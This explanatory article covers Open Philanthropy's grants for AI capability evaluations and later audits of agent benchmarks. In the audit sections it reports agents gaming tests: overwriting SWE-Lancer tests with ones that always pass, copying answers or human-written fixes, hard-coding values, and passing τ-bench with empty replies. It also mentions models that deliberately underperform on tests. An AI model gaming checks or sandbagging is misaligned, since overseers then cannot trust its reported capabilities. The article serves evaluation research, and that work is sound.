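# Open Philanthropy's funding of research on the science and validity of AI evaluations

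## What Open Philanthropy asked for and what it paid for

A capability evaluation is the process of measuring what an AI system can do, from choosing tasks and test conditions to grading and reporting the results. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, issued public calls for work on such evaluations in 2023 and 2025, and part of its money went to research on whether their results can be trusted. The organisation grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and had given more than $4 billion by June 2025, according to Longterm Wiki, a third-party catalogue of grants. It recommends grants to donors, including its partner organisation Good Ventures, so the same grant often appears on both organisations' websites. In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

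Open Philanthropy's interest in this research came from "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises to take some action, such as tightening security or pausing training, once its systems reach a stated level of capability. People who disagree about how fast AI will advance can accept the same commitment, since it requires no action until a system crosses the threshold. But the commitment relies on an accurate test of capability. A test that underestimates capability can let a dangerous system pass as safe, and one that overestimates it can stop work for no reason. Catherine Brewer, who drafted most of Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* in collaboration with Alex Lawsen, wrote there that evaluation methods were probably not mature enough for this role.

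### How a score can mislead

Open Philanthropy took the main term of its 2023 call, construct validity, from psychology. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. Open Philanthropy gave the example of an interview that asks people how satisfied they are with their lives. Some will claim to be happy because that is the respectable answer, so their high scores will be poor evidence of their well-being.

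AI tests have their own validity problems. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks meant for repeated use, and widely used benchmarks tend to end up on the internet, where developers collect training data. If that data includes test questions or answers, which is called contamination, a model can score well from memory. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems all score so high that it no longer tells them apart. A score of 70% also means little without a human baseline, which is the score people get on the same tasks under stated conditions.

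Agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, are harder to test than chatbots. An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions. To get a model's best performance, testers can improve the scaffold, reword the prompts or fine-tune the model (train it further on a chosen set of examples). This is called elicitation, and a low score may only mean that the testers did too little of it. Two narrower kinds of validity also matter. Task validity holds when a system can complete the task if and only if it has the ability under test. A test lacks it if an agent can succeed by finding the answer key in a stray folder. Outcome validity holds when the grader records a success if and only if the system completed the task, so a grader that accepts an empty file fails this condition.

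### The calls of 2023 and 2025

Ajeya Cotra's *Two New Requests for Proposals* (2023) announced two calls on 10 November. The larger one was for benchmarks of AI agents on consequential real-world tasks. The slides for its launch webinar, *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, described the dispute behind it. Some people expected large language models to automate most remote jobs within a few years, while others thought they were a parlour trick.

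Existing benchmarks could not settle disagreements about the danger of AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, sceptical and worried experts made the same predictions about scores on MATH and MMLU, two benchmarks of exam-style questions, but still disagreed about the danger. Open Philanthropy wanted tests on which a high score would worry sceptics and a low score would reassure worried experts. It prioritised construct validity, tasks with large consequences, and scales on which performance would rise gradually instead of jumping from failure to success. It favoured tasks from real professions, and anyone proposing a video game or board game had to argue that success in it would carry over to the real world. Open Philanthropy expected to pay $300,000 to $3 million per project. It closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million in grants.

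The benchmark call excluded surveys, forecasts and randomised trials, which belonged to the companion call, Open Philanthropy's *RFP on studying and forecasting the real-world impacts of systems* built from language models. For the companion call, Open Philanthropy was especially interested in conditional forecasts, in which experts say what would happen in the world if AI reached a certain benchmark score. Such forecasts bear directly on validity because experts must state what a score would be evidence of. Open Philanthropy closed the companion call in May 2024 after awarding $2 million in grants, including one for a panel of experts to forecast AI's capabilities and economic effects. It had spent about twelve times as much through the benchmark call.

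Open Philanthropy's 2025 call, announced on the Effective Altruism Forum and open until 1 April, offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million. It covered three areas: harder agent benchmarks tied to global catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and the automation of AI research; the science of evaluation; and ways to give outside evaluators secure access to companies' models.

Open Philanthropy's rules for new benchmarks already reflected some of the science. Applicants had to keep a representative set of test questions private, measure the difference between public and private scores, and document the model, scaffold and prompts. The benchmarks also had to be difficult, because models were already scoring well on hard existing tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7%, compared with 56% for the previous best AI and 69.7% for experts recruited by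 OpenAI.

### The questions in the science strand

The science strand started from the complaint that evaluators could see what a model did today but had little idea what the next model would do, or what the same model would do with better software around it. Applicants could study any capability, as long as the findings might apply to dangerous ones.

One group of questions concerned scaling, or how scores change with model size, computing power and elicitation. Elicitation, unlike the other two, has no natural unit, so Open Philanthropy asked for ways to quantify it, for curves showing how much scores rise with additional effort, and for rules on when a new technique should lead testers to re-evaluate a model already in use. The findings it cited were mixed. *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* reported a gain of 26 percentage points from fine-tuning GPT-4 and no statistically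 significant gain from improvements to the agent. Yet METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's o1 did significantly better after changes to the scaffold. If testers' effort can change a score by 26 points, scores obtained with different amounts of effort are hard to compare.

A second set dealt with how capabilities relate to each other. Testing whether an agent can carry out a long research project is slow and expensive. If a cheap test predicted the result, evaluators could save the expensive one for models likely to do well on it, and look more closely at any model that didn't fit the pattern. Open Philanthropy cited *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, which reduced the scores of many models to three underlying components. Each rises log-linearly with computing power, so every tenfold increase in computing power adds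 roughly the same amount. Open Philanthropy wanted researchers to test this on the next generation of models, and to extend it to elicitation and to the computing power a model uses while answering. It also asked whether the pattern would hold if model architecture changed, because otherwise forecasts based on past models could fail when a new kind of model arrived.

The questions on baselines and measurement were more practical. Open Philanthropy asked how to grade a task that takes days, when a pass-or-fail grade discards most of what happened, and how much human labour went into the prompts and the scaffold. It also wanted measurable thresholds for world-class human performance and for the minimum capability that would enable serious harm. It also asked when a high score on a dangerous-capability test would justify action. This is the if-then problem again, and better statistics alone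 will not solve it, because someone must also argue that performance on the tested task is evidence of potential harm.

The last group was about misleading results. Open Philanthropy asked whether a developer can fine-tune a model for a particular test without outsiders noticing, how evaluators should deal with contamination in public test sets, and how they could correct for models that deliberately underperform on tests. It suggested fresh, uncontaminated versions of leading benchmarks, reruns with better human baselines and stronger elicitation, and bounties for anyone who beat the scores that companies report.

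The FrontierMath scores in the call show how hard it can be for outsiders to interpret a result. Leading models scored under 2% on this benchmark of unpublished mathematics problems at its release, and by early 2025 OpenAI reported 25% for o3. Open Philanthropy added in a note that OpenAI had run the test itself, had used much more computing power, and had access to the benchmark. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 questions, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50. This access does not prove that o3's score was too high, but outsiders could not tell from the score alone whether it was.

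A week before the deadline, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker posted a last appeal for proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum. The grantmaker wrote that many strong benchmark proposals had come in, but that there were still easy opportunities in evaluation science and third-party access. The post included some personal suggestions for projects, such as extending good statistical practice from question-answering tests to tests of agents, or measuring how much more performance AI companies can get out of their models than outsiders can.

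### Where the money went

The grants followed the same pattern. The table lists those closest to the subject, with award dates where known.

| Recipient (project leader) | Amount | Award date | Purpose | Call that paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kang | $680,000 | – | Theory and experiments to understand capability benchmarks | AI governance call |
| University of Illinois Foundation (Daniel Kang) | $800,000 | January 2024 | Benchmarks of agents on hacking tasks | 2023 call |
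| Daniel Kang | $265,000 | April 2025 | Further hacking benchmarks | 2023 call |
| Princeton University (Arvind Narayanan) | $863,143 | – | Benchmark of AI research and development | 2023 call |
| Cambridge in America (Lorenzo Pacchiardi, José Hernández-Orallo, Lucy Cheke) | $517,693 | July 2024 | Benchmark of agents on data science | 2023 call |
| Stanford University (Tatsunori Hashimoto) | $880,000 | – | Large experiment on AI-generated research ideas | 2023 call |
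| Center for Open Science | $1,700,000 | – | Benchmark of evaluating, replicating and conducting research | 2023 call |
| University of California, Berkeley (Dawn Song) | $3,390,000 | June 2025 | Benchmark of complete cyberattacks | 2025 call |

Only the first of these grants has understanding benchmarks as its stated purpose. Good Ventures describes it as two years of support for a better theoretical and empirical understanding of them. That is close to a definition of the science strand, but the money came through a separate call on AI governance. Kang, who also co-wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for finding flaws in agent tests, received the other two grants to build hacking benchmarks. Open Philanthropy lists the earlier one as *University of Illinois Foundation — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*. The later one, which Good Ventures lists as *Daniel Kang — LLM Hacking Benchmarks*, was funded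 through the 2023 call nine months after it closed.

The grants to Princeton, Cambridge and Stanford are similar. Narayanan's group at Princeton reruns other people's agent evaluations, the Cambridge researchers work on predicting what models will do, and Hashimoto's group at Stanford has compared AI research ideas with human ones. All of this work bears on validity, but Open Philanthropy describes the Princeton grant as funding for a new benchmark. Good Ventures' *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark* and Open Philanthropy's own page give the same purpose for the Cambridge grant. Open Philanthropy shouldn't be credited with everything these groups have published, and only the acknowledgements in each paper can show which work it funded. The Stanford amount comes from Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark*. The link between the Stanford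 and Princeton grants and the 2023 call relies on copies of the grant notices in Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — LLM-Generated Research Ideation Benchmark* and *Princeton University — AI R&D Benchmark*.

Open Philanthropy's grant to the Center for Open Science paid for a test of whether language models can evaluate, replicate and conduct scientific research. The center's name makes the grant easy to misread as funding a study of whether AI evaluations are reproducible, but replication here is a task for the models.

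Grants from the 2025 call carry a set phrase, "projects related to improving LLM capability evaluations". The only grant found with that wording is for the Berkeley cyberattack benchmark, described in Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Cyberoffense Benchmark*, which belongs to the call's benchmark strand. No grant from the science strand has been found, nor has a total for the 2025 call. Science grants may exist without a public notice or under other wording. Going by the public record, though, Open Philanthropy described the science of evaluation in detail but funded it, if at all, through other channels.

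The table excludes two well-known projects. OpenAI commissioned Epoch AI's FrontierMath, which the 2025 call praised. Canary, a collaboration between METR and the research institute RAND, develops tests for dangerous capabilities before new systems come out, and RAND's *Canary* lists the science of evaluation among the project's aims. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that Canary raised about $38 million through the Audacious Project, a collaborative funding initiative, including about $17 million for METR. Because that is the total raised through the whole initiative, it cannot be counted as Open Philanthropy's funding. METR's team also could not have applied to the 2023 benchmark call, because Cotra, who led the call, is married to Paul Christiano, then head of the team's parent organisation.

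The third strand had a much larger precedent than anything in the table. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* lists $10,943,400 over two years for software that would let outsiders test a company's model without seeing its inner workings. Longterm Wiki is the only source for that figure, and it doesn't link the grant to a call for proposals.

### Two objections and the replies

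In July 2024 the pseudonymous forum user defun (2024) objected in *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* that the 2023 call was funding academics who build more capable agents, so a funder worried about AI risk might be subsidising the work that worries it. One grant of $1,045,620 went to Princeton for a software engineering benchmark under Karthik Narasimhan, whose stated goal is to build intelligent agents. Another, of $547,452, went to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of office work under Graham Neubig, a co-founder of a company that develops an AI software engineer.

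Open Philanthropy had anticipated this objection. Its rules excluded proposals whose main aim was a better agent, and at the launch webinar Max Nadeau, speaking for the funder, said that most of the effort should go into measurement. He added that some agent-building was unavoidable because testers need a capable agent to show what current models can do. One commenter, replying to defun, granted that money for good work can subsidise harmful work, but pointed out that a benchmark is unusually easy to inspect, so a funder can tell whether it got what it paid for. The same commenter found "advancing capabilities" too crude a category, but was mildly sceptical of the grants because they thought such projects often turn out underwhelming. Another commenter thought that drawing two strong academics towards AI safety could justify the cost if others followed them. The exclusion rule answers only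 half of the objection, since it applies to the funded project but not to the rest of a laboratory's work.

The other objection is that measuring capabilities, especially through elicitation, speeds up their development, because a record of which techniques get the most out of a model is also a guide to improving it. A reader raised this in a comment on the grantmaker's 2025 post, and proposed applying the techniques discovered over the years to an old model instead, to see how its best performance had changed. The grantmaker liked the idea but replied that only work on frontier models shows how high current scores can go and what more effort would achieve. The grantmaker also thought that researchers outside the leading companies were unlikely to accelerate progress much and could keep their methods private.

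Before the 2023 calls went out, Ajeya Cotra put the general form of this worry to 47 senior people in AI risk. *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023) reported 30 replies, of which 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. First instincts were less settled, and 11 of the 30 were torn. One undecided respondent feared that evaluations would give a false sense of security and that nobody had a workable plan for responding to bad news. A forum commenter fairly criticised the method because an influential funder had picked the respondents, knew who they were, and opened the request by saying that it wanted to launch the project. Cotra wanted to know whether most informed people would have stopped the calls. The replies are decent evidence that they would not, but much weaker evidence about how large the acceleration would be.

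### After the 2025 call

On 14 April 2025 Open Philanthropy stopped taking applications to the evaluations call and directed later proposals to its call on AI governance. Evaluation research fitted under that call's "technical AI governance" category, but now competed with proposals on law, policy and international relations. A first grant would typically be $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The governance call closed on 25 January 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says that the funder was moving staff towards finding gaps and filling them on its own initiative, and that it will probably open more governance calls at some point.

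Coefficient Giving no longer has a separate fund for forecasting, the subject of the 2024 expert panel. In February 2026, while applications for AI forecasting tools were still under review, its *Request for Proposals* for that work carried a notice that the Forecasting Fund was winding down and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund stopped being active on 30 March. Coefficient Giving still makes what it calls key forecasting grants through other funds, including Navigating Transformative AI.

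## Audits and reruns of existing benchmarks

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

In July 2025 Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois and co-authors from ten other institutions published the Agentic Benchmark Checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025). The paper lists Open Philanthropy as a partial funder but doesn't name a grant.

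The checklist covers task validity (whether completing a task reflects the ability being tested) and outcome validity (whether the grade reflects completion). Problems with either can make scores too high or too low. For example, a shortcut can let a weak agent pass, and a broken website can make a capable agent fail.

To build the checklist, Zhu and colleagues collected 17 agent benchmarks that major AI companies had used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They combined good practices from these benchmarks with faults that others had reported, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience building benchmarks. The checklist has 43 items: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting. For instance, developers should clear leftover data between tasks and keep the answers where the agent cannot reach them. A grader that searches a reply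 for the right answer must not give credit to an agent that lists every possible answer.

They then scored ten of the benchmarks, giving one point for each item satisfied, and ran experiments to measure the flaws. Seven benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten fell short on reporting. Nine gave no measure of statistical significance, and nine did not report how a trivial agent would score, although that check is easy to run.

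The paper puts the resulting relative errors at up to 100%. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance software jobs, kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could overwrite the files without the password. By substituting a test that always passes, it could score 100% without doing any of the work. Other flaws lowered scores. In OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer tasks, 13 of the 46 problems in the Chrome section had broken because live websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 percentage points.

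### Weak tests and empty answers

SWE-bench gives an agent a real bug report from the code-sharing site GitHub and grades its fix with unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as intended. One task involves a charting library that mishandled missing data when fitting a curve. The test covered only points with both coordinates missing. An IBM agent submitted a fix that discards missing values from the two coordinate columns separately and stops with an error if the columns then differ in length. The fix passed the test, even though it can fail when only one coordinate is missing.

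Earlier work that Zhu and colleagues cite found false passes like this on about 5% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a version with manually vetted tests. Top agents' scores are close enough for this to reorder the leaderboard. It is unclear how many of the top 50 positions were wrong, because the paper gives 24% in its main text and 40.9% in an appendix for the same benchmark.

τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service for a simulated airline and a simulated shop, has a flaw in its grading. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. The grader checks whether the database ends in the correct state, which for these requests means unchanged. An agent that returns an empty reply also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

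An agent passes an impossible task if it leaves the database unchanged. In the airline section, 38% of tasks are impossible, so an agent that does nothing fails every possible task but still scores 38%, which is higher than the 35% scored by an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In the retail section, only 6% of tasks are impossible, so doing nothing scores 6%.

Suppose two agents attempt 100 airline tasks, of which 62 are possible and 38 are impossible. Agent A completes 31 of the possible tasks but makes a forbidden change in 29 of the impossible ones. It passes the other 9 and scores 40%. Agent B completes 4 possible tasks and returns an empty reply to everything else. Its empty replies pass all 38 impossible tasks, so it scores 42%. The benchmark ranks B above A, although A completes half of the possible tasks and B completes about 6%. Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks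 would expose this problem, and a grader that required an explicit refusal on impossible tasks would fix it.

Zhu and colleagues describe this flaw as a failure of task validity in their introduction but classify it as one of outcome validity in their results. Both descriptions fit, because the agent passes without the ability being tested and the grader wrongly counts a lack of response as a refusal. The distinction between the two kinds of validity is more useful for finding flaws than for counting them.

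### Repairing CVE-Bench

The same group applied the checklist to its own CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications with known security holes. One attack adds a SLEEP command to a database query so that the database pauses only if a guess about its contents is true. The attacker learns the contents by timing the replies. The grader checked only whether SLEEP appeared in the database log, so an agent could pass by writing the word anywhere in a query. According to Zhu and colleagues, this flaw inflated performance by 32.5%.

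Another attack makes the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed this test in every trial run, which made the researchers suspicious. The agents could reach the server themselves over a shared network, and blocking that route lowered success rates by 10%.

The paper's headline result for CVE-Bench is a large reduction in overestimation, 33 points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. But the same group wrote the checklist, the benchmark and the repairs, so the result is little evidence of how well outsiders would do with the checklist or how many faults remained.

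### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The checklist can uncover a flaw that no agent has yet exploited. Finding out what agents do in practice requires running them and reading the logs, the step-by-step records of their actions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), from Arvind Narayanan's group at Princeton, did this for nine models on nine benchmarks of coding, web navigation, science and customer service. Its acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and two Princeton programmes, as well as OpenAI, which provided free use of its models, some of which were among those tested.

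Published scores were hard to compare because only two of the nine benchmarks had been run with one scaffold on four or more of the models. Kapoor and colleagues wrote software that runs any agent under the same conditions, records every call to a model and its cost, and spreads the work over hundreds of virtual machines. This cut the time for an evaluation from weeks to hours. They made 21,730 runs for about $40,000. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a total cost of about $46,000 after further runs, and a median of roughly $800 to test one agent on a selection of the benchmarks.

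Higher reasoning settings did not reliably improve accuracy, leaving it the same or lower in 21 of 36 comparisons. Scaffolds written for a particular benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 20 of 24 comparisons across two benchmarks. GPT-5 with one web-browsing scaffold cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, and their accuracies differed by two points. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, the ninefold difference in cost cannot be attributed to the scaffold alone.

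The logs contained 2.5 billion tokens, too many to read. Kapoor and colleagues searched the logs of four benchmarks with Docent, a tool that uses a language model to look for behaviour the researchers describe, and checked a sample of the results by hand. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, they found eight cases in which an agent had come across the benchmark's answers online. On other benchmarks, agents wrote plausible values into their code to pass the tests. Some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, which a pass-or-fail grade records as an ordinary failure. In about 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks, the agent had met an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, though the obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure.

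The search also revealed that a scaffold from the official τ-bench repository contained examples from the test itself. The researchers had already paid for runs that used it, and had to discard them.

### CORE-Bench and the choice of scaffold

CORE-Bench, also from Narayanan's group, tests whether agents can reproduce the computations in published papers. In its hardest version, CORE-Bench Hard, an agent receives a paper's code and data, installs the necessary software, runs the code and answers questions about the results. In late 2025 the Princeton team reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% on the 45 tasks with CORE-Agent, the team's standard scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then sent the team a scaffold that uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (2025), Sayash Kapoor reported that the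 same model scored 78% with it.

Carlini had also noticed grading errors. The benchmark accepted answers within a range around the results of three runs of each paper's code. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had zero width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding error. Some questions also had more than one valid reading. After checking by hand, the team marked eight answers as correct and removed a task whose dataset was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. Nobody had noticed these faults when the best agents scored about 20%, because few agents got far enough to trigger them.

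The leaderboard page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, gives scores for four Claude models with both scaffolds. The figures below are from before the regrading.

| Model | With CORE-Agent | With Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |

Opus 4.5 does no better than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, when both use CORE-Agent, but far better when both use Claude Code. Kapoor was unsure why. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to its own scaffold, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and held back stronger ones. Only the rise from 42% with CORE-Agent to 78% with Claude Code compares the two scaffolds under the same grading. The final 95% isn't comparable with the 42%, because the team regraded the Claude Code run but gave no regraded score for CORE-Agent.

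### How much of a difference is chance

Even a flawless benchmark contains only a sample of the possible tasks, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks drawn independently from a large pool. The standard error of the score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 0.049. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side, which gives 60% ± 9.6 points, or roughly 50% to 70%. Intervals calculated this way contain the agent's true success rate in about 95% of samples. Halving the margin takes four times as many tasks.

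CORE-Bench Hard has only 45 tasks, so its margins of error are wider. Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent (plus or minus about 14 points) and 78% with Claude Code (plus or minus about 12). That difference of 16 tasks is too large to attribute to chance. Opus 4.1 passed four fewer tasks with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent, but this was in a single run with each scaffold and could easily be due to chance.

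More tasks or repeated runs do nothing about a bad grader. The agent that does nothing in τ-bench's airline section scores 38% every time.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) re-examined CORE-Bench Hard in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, with support from Coefficient Giving, among others. They used the logs to identify 15 errors in tasks and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts. On their corrected 39-task version, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% (95% interval 36% to 66%) with the CORE-Agent scaffold and 94.9% (83% to 99%) with Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap that large. Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task with CORE-Agent, so the scores reflect the combination of model and scaffold.

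For Opus 4.5, the gap had shrunk from 36 points to 8, with CORE-Agent at 82% and Claude Code at 90%. The tasks, grading and settings had all changed, so it is unclear from the new scores how much of the original gap was due to the scaffold. Still, the smaller gap is a good reason not to treat the near-doubling as a fixed property of Claude Code.

Scaffolds can also produce the same score while solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% with both CORE-Agent and a scaffold called OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. For each task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 each succeeded with at least one scaffold. An evaluator who tested GPT-5.4 with CORE-Agent alone would have missed almost half of the tasks it could solve, which is a serious error if the test is meant to rule out a dangerous capability.

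### The audits of 2026

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 traces (logs of agent runs) from 15 benchmarks. The researchers work at Tencent and two universities and have no known link to Open Philanthropy. They looked for shortcuts that a benchmark had left open and counted a case only if the shortcut had earned credit. For example, they would count an empty submission that received full marks, but not an agent that opened a forbidden file without using it.

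They found cases in 331 of 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, an OpenAI benchmark, and in 24 of 36 traces from AutoLab, a benchmark of automated research. On Frontier Science, agents mostly found the paper behind a question and copied its solution instead of deriving one. No other benchmark had a rate above 22%, and five sets of traces contained no cases.

In five cases the researchers could compare an agent's score with what it would have got without the shortcut. The shortcuts inflated scores by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The smallest increase was in Frontier Science, where traces that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403. The largest was in WildClawBench, where an empty submission got full marks, much as in τ-bench.

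None of this gives a rate for agent benchmarks in general. For five benchmarks, Shao and colleagues audited only traces that already looked suspicious, and Frontier Science accounts for over three-quarters of all cases. They used a language model as judge. On 53 traces that people had labelled, it detected 29 of 38 cases of copying and wrongly flagged two runs with no copying, so the Frontier Science count is more likely too low than too high.

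Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) also used the checklist in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*. They chose it as the most comprehensive framework they could find and turned some of its items into automated searches of logs. Harry Coppock of the UK AI Security Institute co-wrote both papers, so the adoption is not wholly independent. In the easier versions of CORE-Bench, Mohl and colleagues found answers in the plotting code and a grader that rejected "light blue" where it expected "blue". They also found from the logs that some agents on SWE-bench Verified had copied the human-written fix from the project's version history. Zhu and colleagues had missed this fault in their review and passed the benchmark on keeping answers out of agents' reach.

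The automated searches varied in quality, and the one for broken tools could barely distinguish faulty runs from sound ones, so people still have to check the results. Mohl and colleagues calculated how many logs a person needs to check. If 5% of logs contain a flaw and a reader notices 80% of flaws, the reader has a 4% chance of finding one in each log. The chance of finding none in 75 logs is then 0.96 to the power of 75, or just under 5%. An auditor therefore needs to read about 75 logs without finding a flaw, for each pairing of benchmark and model, to be reasonably sure that the flaw rate is below 5%.

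Repairing benchmark tasks can reduce gaming. In a pilot for *Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents gamed 5 of 12 tasks taken from published scientific benchmarks. The researchers then rebuilt their tasks so that agents could not see the test data, and had a separate agent do the grading. Their auditors, which had caught every known case of cheating in the pilot, flagged no runs in the main experiment.

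But a benchmark without grading faults may still measure the wrong ability. In *Measurement Without Validity*, Caban (2026) cites the audit of ten benchmarks as evidence and adds that graders can agree perfectly about a distorted test. CORE-Bench Hard includes only papers whose code runs in under 45 minutes and requires agents to reproduce only selected results, so a perfect score does not show that an agent can reproduce longer or messier work. Nadgir and colleagues tested 12 agents on 19 new tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics, and the agents scored between 84% and 100%. These scores are evidence that agents can reproduce work in other fields, but not that they can reproduce longer computations.

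Audits can only find faults in tests that exist. Caban cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public benchmarks, which found none that covered self-replication or evading human oversight.

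## Predicting capabilities with statistical models and expert forecasts

If-then commitments need some warning of what AI systems will be able to do, as well as accurate scores for existing systems. Researchers have tried to predict whether a particular model will succeed on a particular task, what score a future model will reach, and when a capability will appear. They mostly use statistics for the first two and ask experts about the third.

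### Success on a single task

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two self-driving systems. One detects every pedestrian by day but often fails at night, so a human can take over after dark. The other performs better on average but fails at random. The first is safer because people know when not to rely on it.

PredictaBoard tests assessors, programs that estimate a model's chance of answering a question correctly before the model sees it. The researchers trained each assessor on one model's record of right and wrong answers, giving it only numerical summaries of each question's wording. They combined 41 models with four ways of summarising text and three prediction methods, which made 492 pairs of model and assessor. The training questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. The test questions came from both MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench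 Hard, a set of difficult problems.

One measure of an assessor is its AUROC, the probability that the assessor gives a higher chance of success to a random question the model got right than to a random question the model got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Most pairs of model and assessor scored close to 0.5, and the best reached about 0.7.

Pacchiardi and colleagues also measured what share of the questions each pair could accept while keeping errors below a limit. The best pairs did well at a 20% limit, but that is not hard when the best model already answers 75% of questions correctly. The share fell sharply at 10% and was close to zero below 5%. Results were worse on BIG-Bench Hard.

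### Rating tasks by the abilities they demand

A question's wording is a poor guide to its difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead rated each question by what it demands of whoever answers it. They wrote 18 scales, each from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne has moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth rating records how hard the answer is to guess.

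GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. The ratings exposed some problems with construct validity. A set of civil service exam questions was supposed to measure logical reasoning, but answering them also took considerable ability on most of the other scales. The questions in several benchmarks of reasoning about time covered such a narrow range of difficulty that they could hardly separate stronger models from weaker ones.

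To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers take the questions at each level of demand and discard any that demand more on another scale. They plot the model's success rate at each level and fit a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape as demand rises. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, had an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding enough level-5 questions to the test would lower that percentage below 40 but leave the ability at 4.3.

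A simple version of the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(d − a))),

where d is the demand, a is the ability and s is the steepness of the curve. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 and s is 1.5. At demand level 3 its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. At level 5 it is 1 / (1 + e^(1.5)), or about 18%. With a flatter curve, where s is 0.5, the chances are 62% and 38%. The ability is the same, but knowing it is much less useful for predicting any one answer. In the study, the curves for knowledge of the social sciences distinguished success from failure least well.

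A real question involves several demands at once, so to make predictions Zhou and colleagues trained a separate assessor for each of 15 models on all 19 ratings. They compared these assessors with one based on word embeddings (numerical summaries of the words in a question) and with a small Llama model fine-tuned to predict success. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward stronger models.

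| Questions being predicted | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings made little difference on familiar tasks but helped on unfamiliar benchmarks, where word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. The predicted probabilities were also accurate on average, with an error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unfamiliar benchmarks. The ratings explain only part of the improvement over PredictaBoard's 0.7. Word embeddings alone reached 0.81 here, probably because success is easier to predict across 20 benchmarks of varying difficulty than within a single exam.

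Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the hardest to predict on unfamiliar benchmarks. The AUROC for OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because their collection had too few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. That is plausible, since o1 answered 84% correctly, but they have not tested it with harder questions. The collection also excluded tasks with long or multiple valid answers and included little that resembled an agent's work, so the results are weak evidence about the dangerous capabilities that most concern Open Philanthropy.

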